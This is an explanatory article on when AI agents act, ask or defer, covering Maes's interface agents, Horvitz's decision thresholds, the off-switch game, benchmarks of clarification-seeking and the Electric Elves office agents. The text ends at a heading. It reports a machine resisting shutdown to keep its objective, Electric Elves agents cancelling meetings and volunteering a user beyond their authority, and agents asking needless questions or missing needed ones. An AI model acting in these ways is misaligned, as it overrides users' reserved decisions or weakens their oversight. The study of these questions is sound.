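# How AI agents earn user trust: when they act, when they ask, and which decisions users keep

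## What does it mean to trust an agent with decisions?

An AI agent is software that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending mail, moving meetings or running code. Researchers were building such programs for office calendars and mailboxes by the early 1990s. Today's versions run on large language models and also browse the web, shop and repair software. Their makers do not agree on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. Neither definition specifies how much the agent may decide without asking, which is usually what matters to the person handing over the work.

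Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, designed an assistant at the MIT Media Lab that could accept or decline an invitation, ask for a different time, and change or cancel a meeting it had set up. Suppose a professor using it receives an invitation that clashes with her weekly hour with a student. The agent could accept and move the student's meeting, decline, ask her, or wait. The rule it uses to choose, whether someone wrote it or the agent learned it, is its decision policy. The professor has delegated her calendar, which means she has given the agent a task and some authority over how to do it. She may still want to decide for herself whether to cancel on a student, even if the agent would nearly always choose as she does. A decision she keeps in this way is a reserved decision. If she allowed the agent only to move meetings and it cancels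 one, it has overreached, even if she is glad of the free hour.

### Competence and trust

Pattie Maes, the second designer of that assistant, split the difficulty into two problems, competence and trust, in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents*, the competence problem is how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how, and the trust problem is how to guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating.

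Maes thought that existing approaches did badly on both competence and trust. Users could write the agent's rules themselves, such as rules for sorting mail, but then the agent's competence and their trust in it depended on how well they programmed. Or engineers could build in extensive expertise about the task and the user. This took a lot of work, the agent's knowledge was fixed at delivery, and users who had not written the program might have little idea of its limits.

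Her alternative was an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing and learns by watching. The calendar assistant stores each situation as 32 details about the meeting, any clash and the user's day and week, together with what the user did. For a new invitation it finds the five closest stored situations, giving more weight to details that have gone along with particular actions in the past, and predicts an action from those five. It also computes a confidence:

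confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × N/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest stored case that ended in the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close cases that ended the same way. d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for other actions, and N is the number of the five cases that lie within a fixed maximum distance. Negative results are set to zero. In an invented example, four of the five cases ended in "accept", the nearest at distance 2, and one ended in "decline" at distance 6. The confidence is 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or about 0.92. With only one case of each kind within range, at the same distances, it drops to (1 − 2/6) × 2/5, or about 0.27. An agent with little experience therefore has low confidence even when its best match is good.

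In *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), users set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and keeps a record that the user can call up later. A user might require more confidence before the agent does something hard to reverse. The agent can also justify a suggestion by pointing to similar past cases in which the user did the same thing.

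The agent's gradual improvement was deliberate. Maes and Kozierok accepted the objection, which they credited to the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman, that an agent with full powers from the first day would make users feel they had lost control. An agent that improves week by week gives users time to work out how it decides. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived in Elon University's predictions database.

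The published results support the competence half of this. Kozierok and Maes ran seven agents through several months' worth of invented meetings for an imaginary research group, with scripted replies standing in for users. Wrong predictions became much rarer, and confidence rose for the right ones while staying low for the wrong ones. But nobody in that experiment had a real calendar to lose, or had to decide where to put a threshold; tests with real users were only starting in 1993. The confidence figure is also limited in what it measures. It estimates what the user would do, and leaves out what a mistake would cost, except in so far as the user has thought of that when setting the threshold. (Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the system may start, interrupt or take over a piece of work, brought that cost into the agent's own calculation.)

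### The case for keeping users in command

Shneiderman objected to more than the pace at which agents gain powers. He and Maes debated in public twice in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) gives excerpts from both debates. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each step. One of his examples plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. His team first took odd lines on the screen for a bug, but they turned out to be a single day's drug arrests in one county, where officials had put everyone on a treatment plan at the same time. Shneiderman found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate what people notice in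 a tenth of a second.

His deeper concern was responsibility, a word he said three times in a row when an audience member pressed him. He argued that people who can predict what a tool will do are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it, while talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer. According to the press release from ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second debate, most people also want control and a sense of accomplishment.

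Maes replied that direct manipulation suited a world that was disappearing. Computers now gave access to a vast, constantly changing network, the typical user was no longer a professional, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that overloaded people delegate, and said she would not fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Her lab's Kasbah agents show this kind of delegation. A user could tell one to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12, going no lower than $9, and holding out on price until near the end. The user still set the price range and deadline but left the haggling to the agent. For this to work, Maes said, users must understand what the agent does and where its limits lie, and they must be able to take back control or bypass the agent when they wish.

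By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good visual interfaces. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive software could be useful below the surface, much as a car engine adjusts itself, provided that the car still responds to the pedal as the driver expects. They did not settle who is responsible for an action that the user never directed. Maes said that people should take responsibility for their agents, as they should for other software. But when asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said that she had chosen applications where errors do little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her view of responsibility is easier to accept when an agent recommends a bad web page than when it cancels a meeting with a major donor, or does many of the other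 things that current agents can do with a user's files and passwords.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Maes framed the trust problem in terms of comfort, but a user can be comfortable with an agent that does not deserve trust. The standard vocabulary for this gap comes from research on cockpits, factories and control rooms, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as delegating, approving, or leaving the result unchecked. They argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People base their trust on the system's performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works)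 and purpose (why its designers built it).

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which Lee and See call "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse is relying on automation in ways that violate its critical assumptions, and disuse is rejecting capabilities that it does have. An example of misuse occurred during the second 1997 debate, where Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the debate with that camera, unaware that it focused only on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. When he pointed it at the stage, it focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost every photograph was unusable. As an example of disuse, Shneiderman said that pilots and nuclear operators tend to switch off an automatic system when an emergency leaves them unsure what it will do, even when it might have helped.

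Trust in an agent should be calibrated for each type of task rather than for the agent as a whole. If the calendar assistant handles weekly seminars almost perfectly but guesses badly about one-off invitations, no single level of trust in it is right. The professor's record of past decisions helps her only if she breaks it down by type of meeting.

Users' behaviour does not always match their attitude to an agent, which matters when reading any study of trust. A user with forty approvals waiting may click through them without trusting the agent. Another may think the agent excellent and still decline to let it cancel on students, because that decision is hers. It would be wrong to count this as disuse, since she is not rejecting the agent's ability. Others hold back because they cannot tell what they are authorising. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants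 hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how far it would act on them. Maes now worries about the opposite error. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, an interview with Rogers, some three decades after the first, she complained that engineers neglect the human side of these systems and that misplaced confidence leads people to trust AI answers when they should not.

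### Grading autonomy

How much trust an agent needs depends on how much it does alone, which engineers have tried to rate on a scale since the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. In the form that later authors usually quote, the human does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

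Maes's calendar agent can move between levels on this scale from one invitation to the next. It is at level 4 when its confidence passes the tell-me threshold and at about level 8 when its confidence passes the do-it threshold. Researchers use the term adjustable autonomy for arrangements like this, in which the share of decisions the agent makes alone can change with the situation. Handing a particular decision to the user, or back to the agent, is called a transfer of control. Level 6 also requires a rule for what happens when the user never sees the message, a problem the Electric Elves office assistants had around 2000.

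An agent can be more automated in some functions than in others, which a single scale of automation doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A mail assistant might collect and rank messages on its own, propose a reply, and leave the sending to its user. Such models describe a system's design better than they predict how people will use it. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that existing models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

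For language-model agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and directs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own parts | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
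| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until blocked or about to do something consequential | Supplies passwords; approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs; can only switch the agent off |

They follow one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools. The level 3 agent might ask how the user wants the report formatted, while the level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. This illustrates their main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent can still consult its user before every step. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and start rubber-stamping as requests pile up, a decline in scrutiny called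 approval fatigue.

The scheme becomes awkward when one number has to describe a whole agent. An assistant that may draft any email but must ask before sending is probably Level 4, but the same label fits one that sends freely and asks only before deleting files. The two expose their users to very different losses. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. These would set a useful ceiling but would not tell users which decisions the agent will leave to them. Their proposed test looks for the least human involvement with which an agent still passes a set of tasks, so it detects decisions that the agent cannot make well. It would not detect decisions that users reserve for themselves, since the agent may make those very well.

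A permission policy is a set of rules, fixed before work starts, for which actions an agent may take, must ask about or must not take. Such a policy describes the drafting assistant more exactly than any level does. The 1993 thresholds were already set separately for each action. The professor could let her agent accept the weekly seminar when it was moderately confident, and set the threshold for cancelling on a student too high for the agent to reach.

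## How should an agent choose between acting, asking and doing nothing?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz had the agent weigh mistakes, a job that Maes's thresholds had left to the user. He hoped to combine the agents Maes favoured with Shneiderman's direct manipulation. His test case was LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something because of it. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to correct, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

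The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The classifier kept learning from each user. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

### A threshold for acting

Horvitz writes the estimate as p(G|E), the probability that the user has goal G given the evidence E. In LookOut, G is wanting to see the calendar or schedule an appointment, and E is the text of the message. The agent can act (A) or not act (¬A), and the user can have the goal (G) or lack it (¬G). Each of the four outcomes gets a utility between 0 and 1, according to how good it is for the user:

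- u(A,G): the agent acts, and the user wanted it to.
- u(A,¬G): the agent acts, and the user did not want it to.
- u(¬A,G): the agent does nothing, although the user wanted help.
- u(¬A,¬G): the agent does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

With p short for p(G|E), the expected utility of acting is p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G). The expected utility of doing nothing is p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G). Let b = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), the gain from a wanted action, and c = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), the loss from an unwanted one. Acting is better when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c, which happens when p is above

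p* = c / (c + b)

How sure the agent must be before acting depends only on the ratio of c to b. If an unwanted action hurts as much as a wanted one helps, the agent should act when it is more than 50% sure. If it hurts nine times as much, the agent should be more than 90% sure. An agent that is 80% sure of what its user wants may therefore be right to open a calendar window but wrong to delete a file.

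The threshold p* also depends on the situation. When a user is deep in another task, an unwanted window annoys her more, so u(A,¬G) falls and p* rises. On a larger screen, the window covers less of her work, so p* falls. It also falls when she is in a hurry, because getting no help is then worse for her.

### Asking as a third option

Horvitz adds the option of asking, which he calls dialog (D). Its utility is u(D,G) if the user wants the action and u(D,¬G) if they don't. Asking is usually a little worse than acting in the first case and much better in the second. Here is an invented example.

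| | The user wants it (G) | The user does not want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Here c is 0.8 and b is 0.6, so without the option to ask, the threshold p* is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. With that option, the expected utility is 0.8 + 0.05p for asking, 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing and 0.2 + 0.8p for acting. The agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.31 (0.2/0.65), act when p is above 0.80 (0.6/0.75), and ask in between. These two cut-offs serve the same purpose as Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds, but they are calculated from the utilities. LookOut's users could keep its default utilities, change them, or set the two thresholds directly.

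Now suppose that the agent is equally competent but questions annoy this user more, so that u(D,G) is 0.70 and u(D,¬G) is 0.60. The expected utility of asking becomes 0.6 + 0.1p, and all three options tie at p = 0.57. Asking is never strictly the best choice, and if questions annoyed her any more than this, the agent should never ask.

The same arithmetic can represent a decision the user wants to keep. If the professor wants to decide for herself whether to cancel on a student, a cancellation made without her is worth less to her than one she approved, even if she would have made the same choice. Setting u(A,G) at 0.7, below u(D,G) at 0.85, makes asking better than acting however confident the agent is that she would want to cancel. But the agent first has to learn that she wants to make this decision herself.

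### Timing, stopping and doing less

Horvitz lists twelve principles for such systems, and several concern the user's control more than the agent's accuracy. One of these is to time services according to the user's attention. His team recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. It could also learn an individual's timing or wait for a fixed period set by the user.

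Another principle is that users should be able to start and stop the service easily. In one mode, LookOut appeared as an animated character that asked its questions aloud. The user could dismiss it by closing the message or by saying "not now" or "go away". If she did not answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a longer wait when LookOut estimated that she was likely to want the service. Disappearing without acting was safe because she could still schedule the meeting by hand later; an agent facing a deadline has no such safe default. Cautious users could leave LookOut in manual mode and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Hovering over the icon showed the action it would have taken. This let users check its judgement before giving it any authority, which is a sensible way to arrive at calibrated trust.

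Horvitz also advises agents to do less, but do it correctly, when they are unsure. If an email said "sometime next week", LookOut opened the calendar to that week instead of guessing a day and hour. In the example above, suppose that showing the week has a utility of 0.7 if the user wants to schedule and 0.9 if she doesn't. Showing the week is then better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25, and better than asking when p is below 0.40. An agent can therefore replace some of its questions with a modest action that the user can easily ignore.

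Horvitz explained clearly that an agent has to know how likely the user is to want something and how much each outcome matters to her. He reported no test of whether his rules served users better than simpler ones would have.

### What deferring is worth

In LookOut, someone enters the utility of asking as a number. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains where that value comes from. The paper addresses the problem that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In the game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either permit it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth zero. In the formal version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch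 Game* (2017), the human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Proposing and waiting is much like an office agent's request for approval. If the human knows U and chooses well, she permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U,0)], the average of the better result in each case. Deciding alone is worth max(E[U],0), because the robot must choose once for all cases. Since max(U,0) is never less than U and never less than zero, its average cannot be less than either, so

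E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

Suppose the professor's agent thinks there is a 90% chance that moving a student's meeting is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −50, because the student is in trouble and needs to talk. Moving it without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If the agent asks, and she knows which case it is, she will move the meeting only in the first case, so the average is 9. Asking is therefore worth 5 more than acting, even though the agent was 90% sure.

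The argument for asking depends on her knowing better than the agent. If she answers wrongly 20% of the time in either case, asking is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, still more than the 4 from going ahead. Once she is wrong more than about 36% of the time, the agent does better by going ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

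They also derive a general result for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her approval depends strongly on the action's worth. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. In the main version of this model, she errs mostly when little is at stake, which favors deferring more than the flat 20% error rate above.

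People do not always judge better than AI. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. This does not refute the off-switch argument, because a person may judge a medical scan worse than a machine and still know best which of her own meetings can move. An agent should therefore ask its user about the things that user knows.

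The game also leaves out the time and attention the professor spends answering. If we subtract k for these, asking is worthwhile only when the gain is more than k. The gain is 5 when she answers perfectly and 2.2 when she makes errors 20% of the time, so a question with k = 3 is worth asking only in the first case. If approval fatigue leads her to approve everything unread, asking is worth 4 − k, which is k less than acting without asking.

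In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. An overconfident agent, however, is hard to correct. Both their model and Horvitz's therefore depend on probabilities that are about right.

### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

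LookOut offered one kind of service and could ask about little else, but a coding agent may be missing any of a dozen details, and it has to notice a gap before it can ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model rewrote each problem report as a short, vague summary. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user to question. The simulated user was another language model that had the full report and answered only from it.

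Instructions that required agents to ask questions raised performance by as much as 74% over agents with only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

Agents did much worse at recognising when to ask. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full report or a vague summary and made questions optional. They told agents either that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). In the table, "needless" is the share of full reports where the agent asked a question, and "missed" is the share of vague summaries where it asked none.

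| Model | Neutral prompt: needless | Neutral prompt: missed | Strong prompt: needless | Strong prompt: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when pressed to ask. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Deepseek asked less. The summaries left out more than real vague reports usually do, so the gaps should have been easy to spot. However, the researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so they would miss questions from an agent that investigated for longer before asking.

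The Claude Sonnet models asked better questions because they explored the code first, then asked about what they could not find there. Qwen and Deepseek often asked about details that were in the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four questions per problem as Qwen did from six. Horvitz wrote in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) that a system might pause for "additional sensing" as well as for dialog. Looking something up is therefore another option alongside acting, asking and waiting, and an agent should usually try it before asking a question if it doesn't burden the user.

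The models in *Ambig-SWE* are from 2024 and 2025, and later work has improved on simple prompting. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to spot missing information, so that the coding agent did not also have to judge whether it knew enough. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of vague versions of the same kind of problem, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *Ask or Assume?* calls this "well-calibrated uncertainty", but that term overstates the result, because a hard task can come with complete instructions. Calibration in the ordinary sense would require the agent's estimates to match how often information was in fact missing.

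The problem persists with newer models. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method "often miss necessary questions". It proposes a method that collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. When at most five questions were allowed, this method best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones, for agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the paper compares its own method with competing ones, the results are better evidence that there is room for improvement than that its method is the best.

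An agent can also have all the evidence (Horvitz's E) and still carry on without using it to decide whether to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes coding agents that have an edit refused, find that the file belongs to the system administrator, and fail to change its permissions, yet do not conclude that they should hand the task back. The paper proposes a program around the agent that recognises such patterns and adds a short reminder with a partly completed request for help.

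### Preferences that no question will find

Coding tasks suit Horvitz's model fairly well because there is usually a fact to find out, such as what the program should do. Shopping and travel are harder. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 scenarios of each, with simulated users who have four kinds of preferences. Some are firm but unstated, such as a shoe size, and some are flexible. Others are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. The rest form only after the agent mentions an option, as when a runner learns that shoes can have carbon-fibre plates and decides she wants them.

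The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. In completed shopping tasks, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm but unstated preferences, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that arose only during the conversation.

The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent declare, before every step, whether it had an uncertainty to raise with the user. This did not reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 96% with an ordinary prompt to 23%, because it kept asking until it ran out of conversation turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5, and its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. Even a slight inconvenience to the user from each extra message would have outweighed that gain.

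Horvitz assumes that the user already has a goal, which the agent can infer or ask about. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates cannot tell the agent that she wants them, even if it asks whether she has any other preferences. The agent has to show her a shoe that has them, which is neither acting on her behalf nor asking in Horvitz's sense.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Thresholds work only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. For example, when it is 85% sure, it should be right about 85% of the time. In the first example, the agent acts when its probability is above 0.80. If it is 85% sure but right only 60% of the time in such cases, the formula is still correct, but it leads the agent to act for an expected utility of 0.68 when asking would have given 0.83.

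LookOut's training shows how easily this can happen. Half of its training messages were relevant to the calendar. If only one message in ten is relevant in a real inbox, and nothing corrects for the difference, a message that the classifier rates at 0.80 has a probability of about 0.31 of being relevant. In the example, the agent should start acting at 0.80, but at 0.31 it is barely worth asking. LookOut's continued learning would have helped, but only after it had seen enough of the user's mail.

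Language models can state how sure they are, which is convenient but unreliable. Moghaddam and Alipour, who reviewed 50 works on human-AI collaboration, report that models rarely express doubt unless prompted, and that the confidence they do express is strongly skewed towards overconfidence. They also say that a simple confidence threshold is enough only under restrictive conditions.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) still comes close to LookOut's rule. Its prompt has the model rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in the action, and requires it to ask for clarification when the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0 means the request specifies every detail, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. Separating uncertainty from confidence is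 useful because an agent can be sure how to book a flight without knowing which day its user wants to leave. But the ratings describe how incomplete a request is and are not probabilities, so a designer can't calculate the right threshold from c and b without first checking how often a question at each rating would have changed what the agent did.

Conformal prediction, which Moghaddam and Alipour also describe, is a more careful method. The designer uses past cases with known answers to work out how many interpretations the agent must keep for the right one to be among them, say, 90% of the time. If more than one remains for a new request, the agent asks. Researchers have used this method to decide when robots should ask for help. The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure when users can ask the agent for anything.

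### Costs that nobody has measured

Even with better probabilities, an agent would still need utilities. Those in the example above are invented, and the studies of language-model agents do not supply real ones, though they do make assumptions about them. For example, Vijayvargiya and colleagues score an agent by the share of reports it classifies correctly, which counts asking a needless question as just as bad as failing to ask a necessary one.

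Which prompt is better for a user depends on how often her requests are vague and how much she minds being asked. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask a question on 81% of vague reports. A moderate prompt to check that it had everything it needed cut that to 9%, but raised the share of clear reports on which it asked needlessly from 0% to 24%. Half of the reports were vague, so the moderate prompt is better unless a needless question is more than three times as bad as a missed one. If only one report in ten were vague, the moderate prompt would be better only if a missed question were more than three times as bad as a needless one.

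How much a question burdens a user also depends on the user. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 settings for how people may want an agent to behave, including how often it should confirm things with them. Agents that adapted to these preferences scored 7.6% higher on user experience on average. The users were simulated and language models did the scoring, although their scores correlated moderately to strongly with human ones. The result makes it seem unlikely that questions burden all users equally, but it doesn't show how large the burden is for any of them.

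The right choice also depends on timing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a user experiment with programmers, studied how different designs of Codellaborator, a coding assistant that offers help without being asked, affected their experience. The paper draws on decades of research in which interruptions harmed people's memory, mood and work. Codellaborator therefore timed its offers to suit the state of the programming task. An offer between two pieces of work should not have the same u(D,¬G), the utility of asking when the user doesn't want the help, as one made halfway through a difficult function. Horvitz had also concluded from his users' reading times that timing matters.

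Records of real use may be a better source of utilities than simulations. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 coding sessions. If a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, they cut the session off just before the objection. They then tested whether other models could find the decision that the user should have had a chance to check. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session was about to delete data that the user wanted to keep. Objections identify decisions that users thought the agent should not have made alone, but they do not show how large each mistake was. They also leave out users who were unhappy but did not complain.

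Horvitz's model treats each decision separately, so even well-measured utilities would go out of date. A user will find the tenth question of the morning more annoying than the first, and if she has just found an unwanted appointment in her calendar, she will mind the next one more. She may also stop delegating to the agent, and the utilities for a single email don't include that loss.

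## What should an agent do when the user does not answer in time?

Horvitz's rule and the off-switch game both assume that the user will answer an agent's questions. That assumption was accurate enough for LookOut, whose user was sitting at the screen and lost little by ignoring its questions. An office agent often has to ask someone who is driving, teaching or asleep while other people wait for the result, so it also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes in time.

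A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran agents in its own office day and night from 1 June 2000. The agents rescheduled meetings, chose presenters for research meetings, tracked where people were and organised lunches (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2002). Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, three members of the group, explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) how the agents decided when to ask and what went wrong at first.

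### The first design and its failures

Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reach her through a dialog box on her workstation, a Palm VII handheld computer or a mobile phone, and a GPS receiver on the handheld showed roughly where she was. If a Friday concluded that its user would be late for a meeting, it could postpone it and inform the other Fridays, which told their users.

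Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday could. But if she didn't reply, her colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start, and each minute of waiting wasted more of their time.

The first version of Friday learned from its user, much as Maes's calendar agent had. Whenever it faced a decision, it recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation, then asked her what she wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm, C4.5, turned her answers into two decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the recorded facts. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday could take it or had to leave the decision to her. An earlier scheduling assistant had used the same algorithm successfully,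 and the group's first tests went well.

However, when the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited for her indefinitely, and so did everyone in the meeting room. The group therefore added a time-out. If she did not respond within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the agents were running around the clock, they made some dramatic mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
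- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and acted when the time-out expired.

The time-out was especially harmful in the second and fourth cases. The tree had correctly left the decision to the user, but after five minutes without an answer, the agent made the decision itself, which it could not do well. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned, and each postponement was small, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other people in the meeting. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle all these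 cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

### Planning for silence

Their solution was to have the agent plan what it would do if no answer came. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a sequence of steps, which the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. Three letters are enough to describe the strategies for one user and one agent:

- H: ask the human user and wait for her decision.
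- A: the agent decides.
- D: change the arrangements with other people to buy time, for example by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

A number in brackets gives the longest time the agent will wait. The first Friday followed H(5)A for every decision it left to its user, meaning it asked, waited up to five minutes for an answer, and then decided for itself. An agent following HDA asks the user, arranges more time if she has not answered, and decides for itself if she still does not reply.

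To compare strategies, the designer needs four inputs. The first is the quality of each party's decision, EQ(t), which depends on how often the decision would be wrong and how much harm a wrong decision would do. It can change with time, since people can better judge whether they will be late as the meeting gets closer. The second is the probability of a reply at each moment, P(t). The third is the wait cost, W(t), the total harm done by having no decision until time t. The fourth is what must be given up to get more time, and how much time that gains.

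The expected utility of a strategy is then

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Each possible moment of decision contributes the quality of a decision made then, less the cost of having waited for it, weighted by how likely the decision is to come at that moment. P and EQ belong to whoever has control at the time. For H(T)A, the integral covers the user's replies up to time T, and a second term covers the agent's decision if she has not replied by then:

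EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

Now suppose that at time s the agent pays a price d to buy v minutes. A decision at some later time t is then worth

EQ(t) − W(s) + W(s − v) − W(t − v) − d

The agent cannot recover the wait cost W(s) built up by time s. After that, the cost grows as if the clock had been set back v minutes, so it grows more slowly at first if waiting gets worse as the meeting approaches.

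### A worked example

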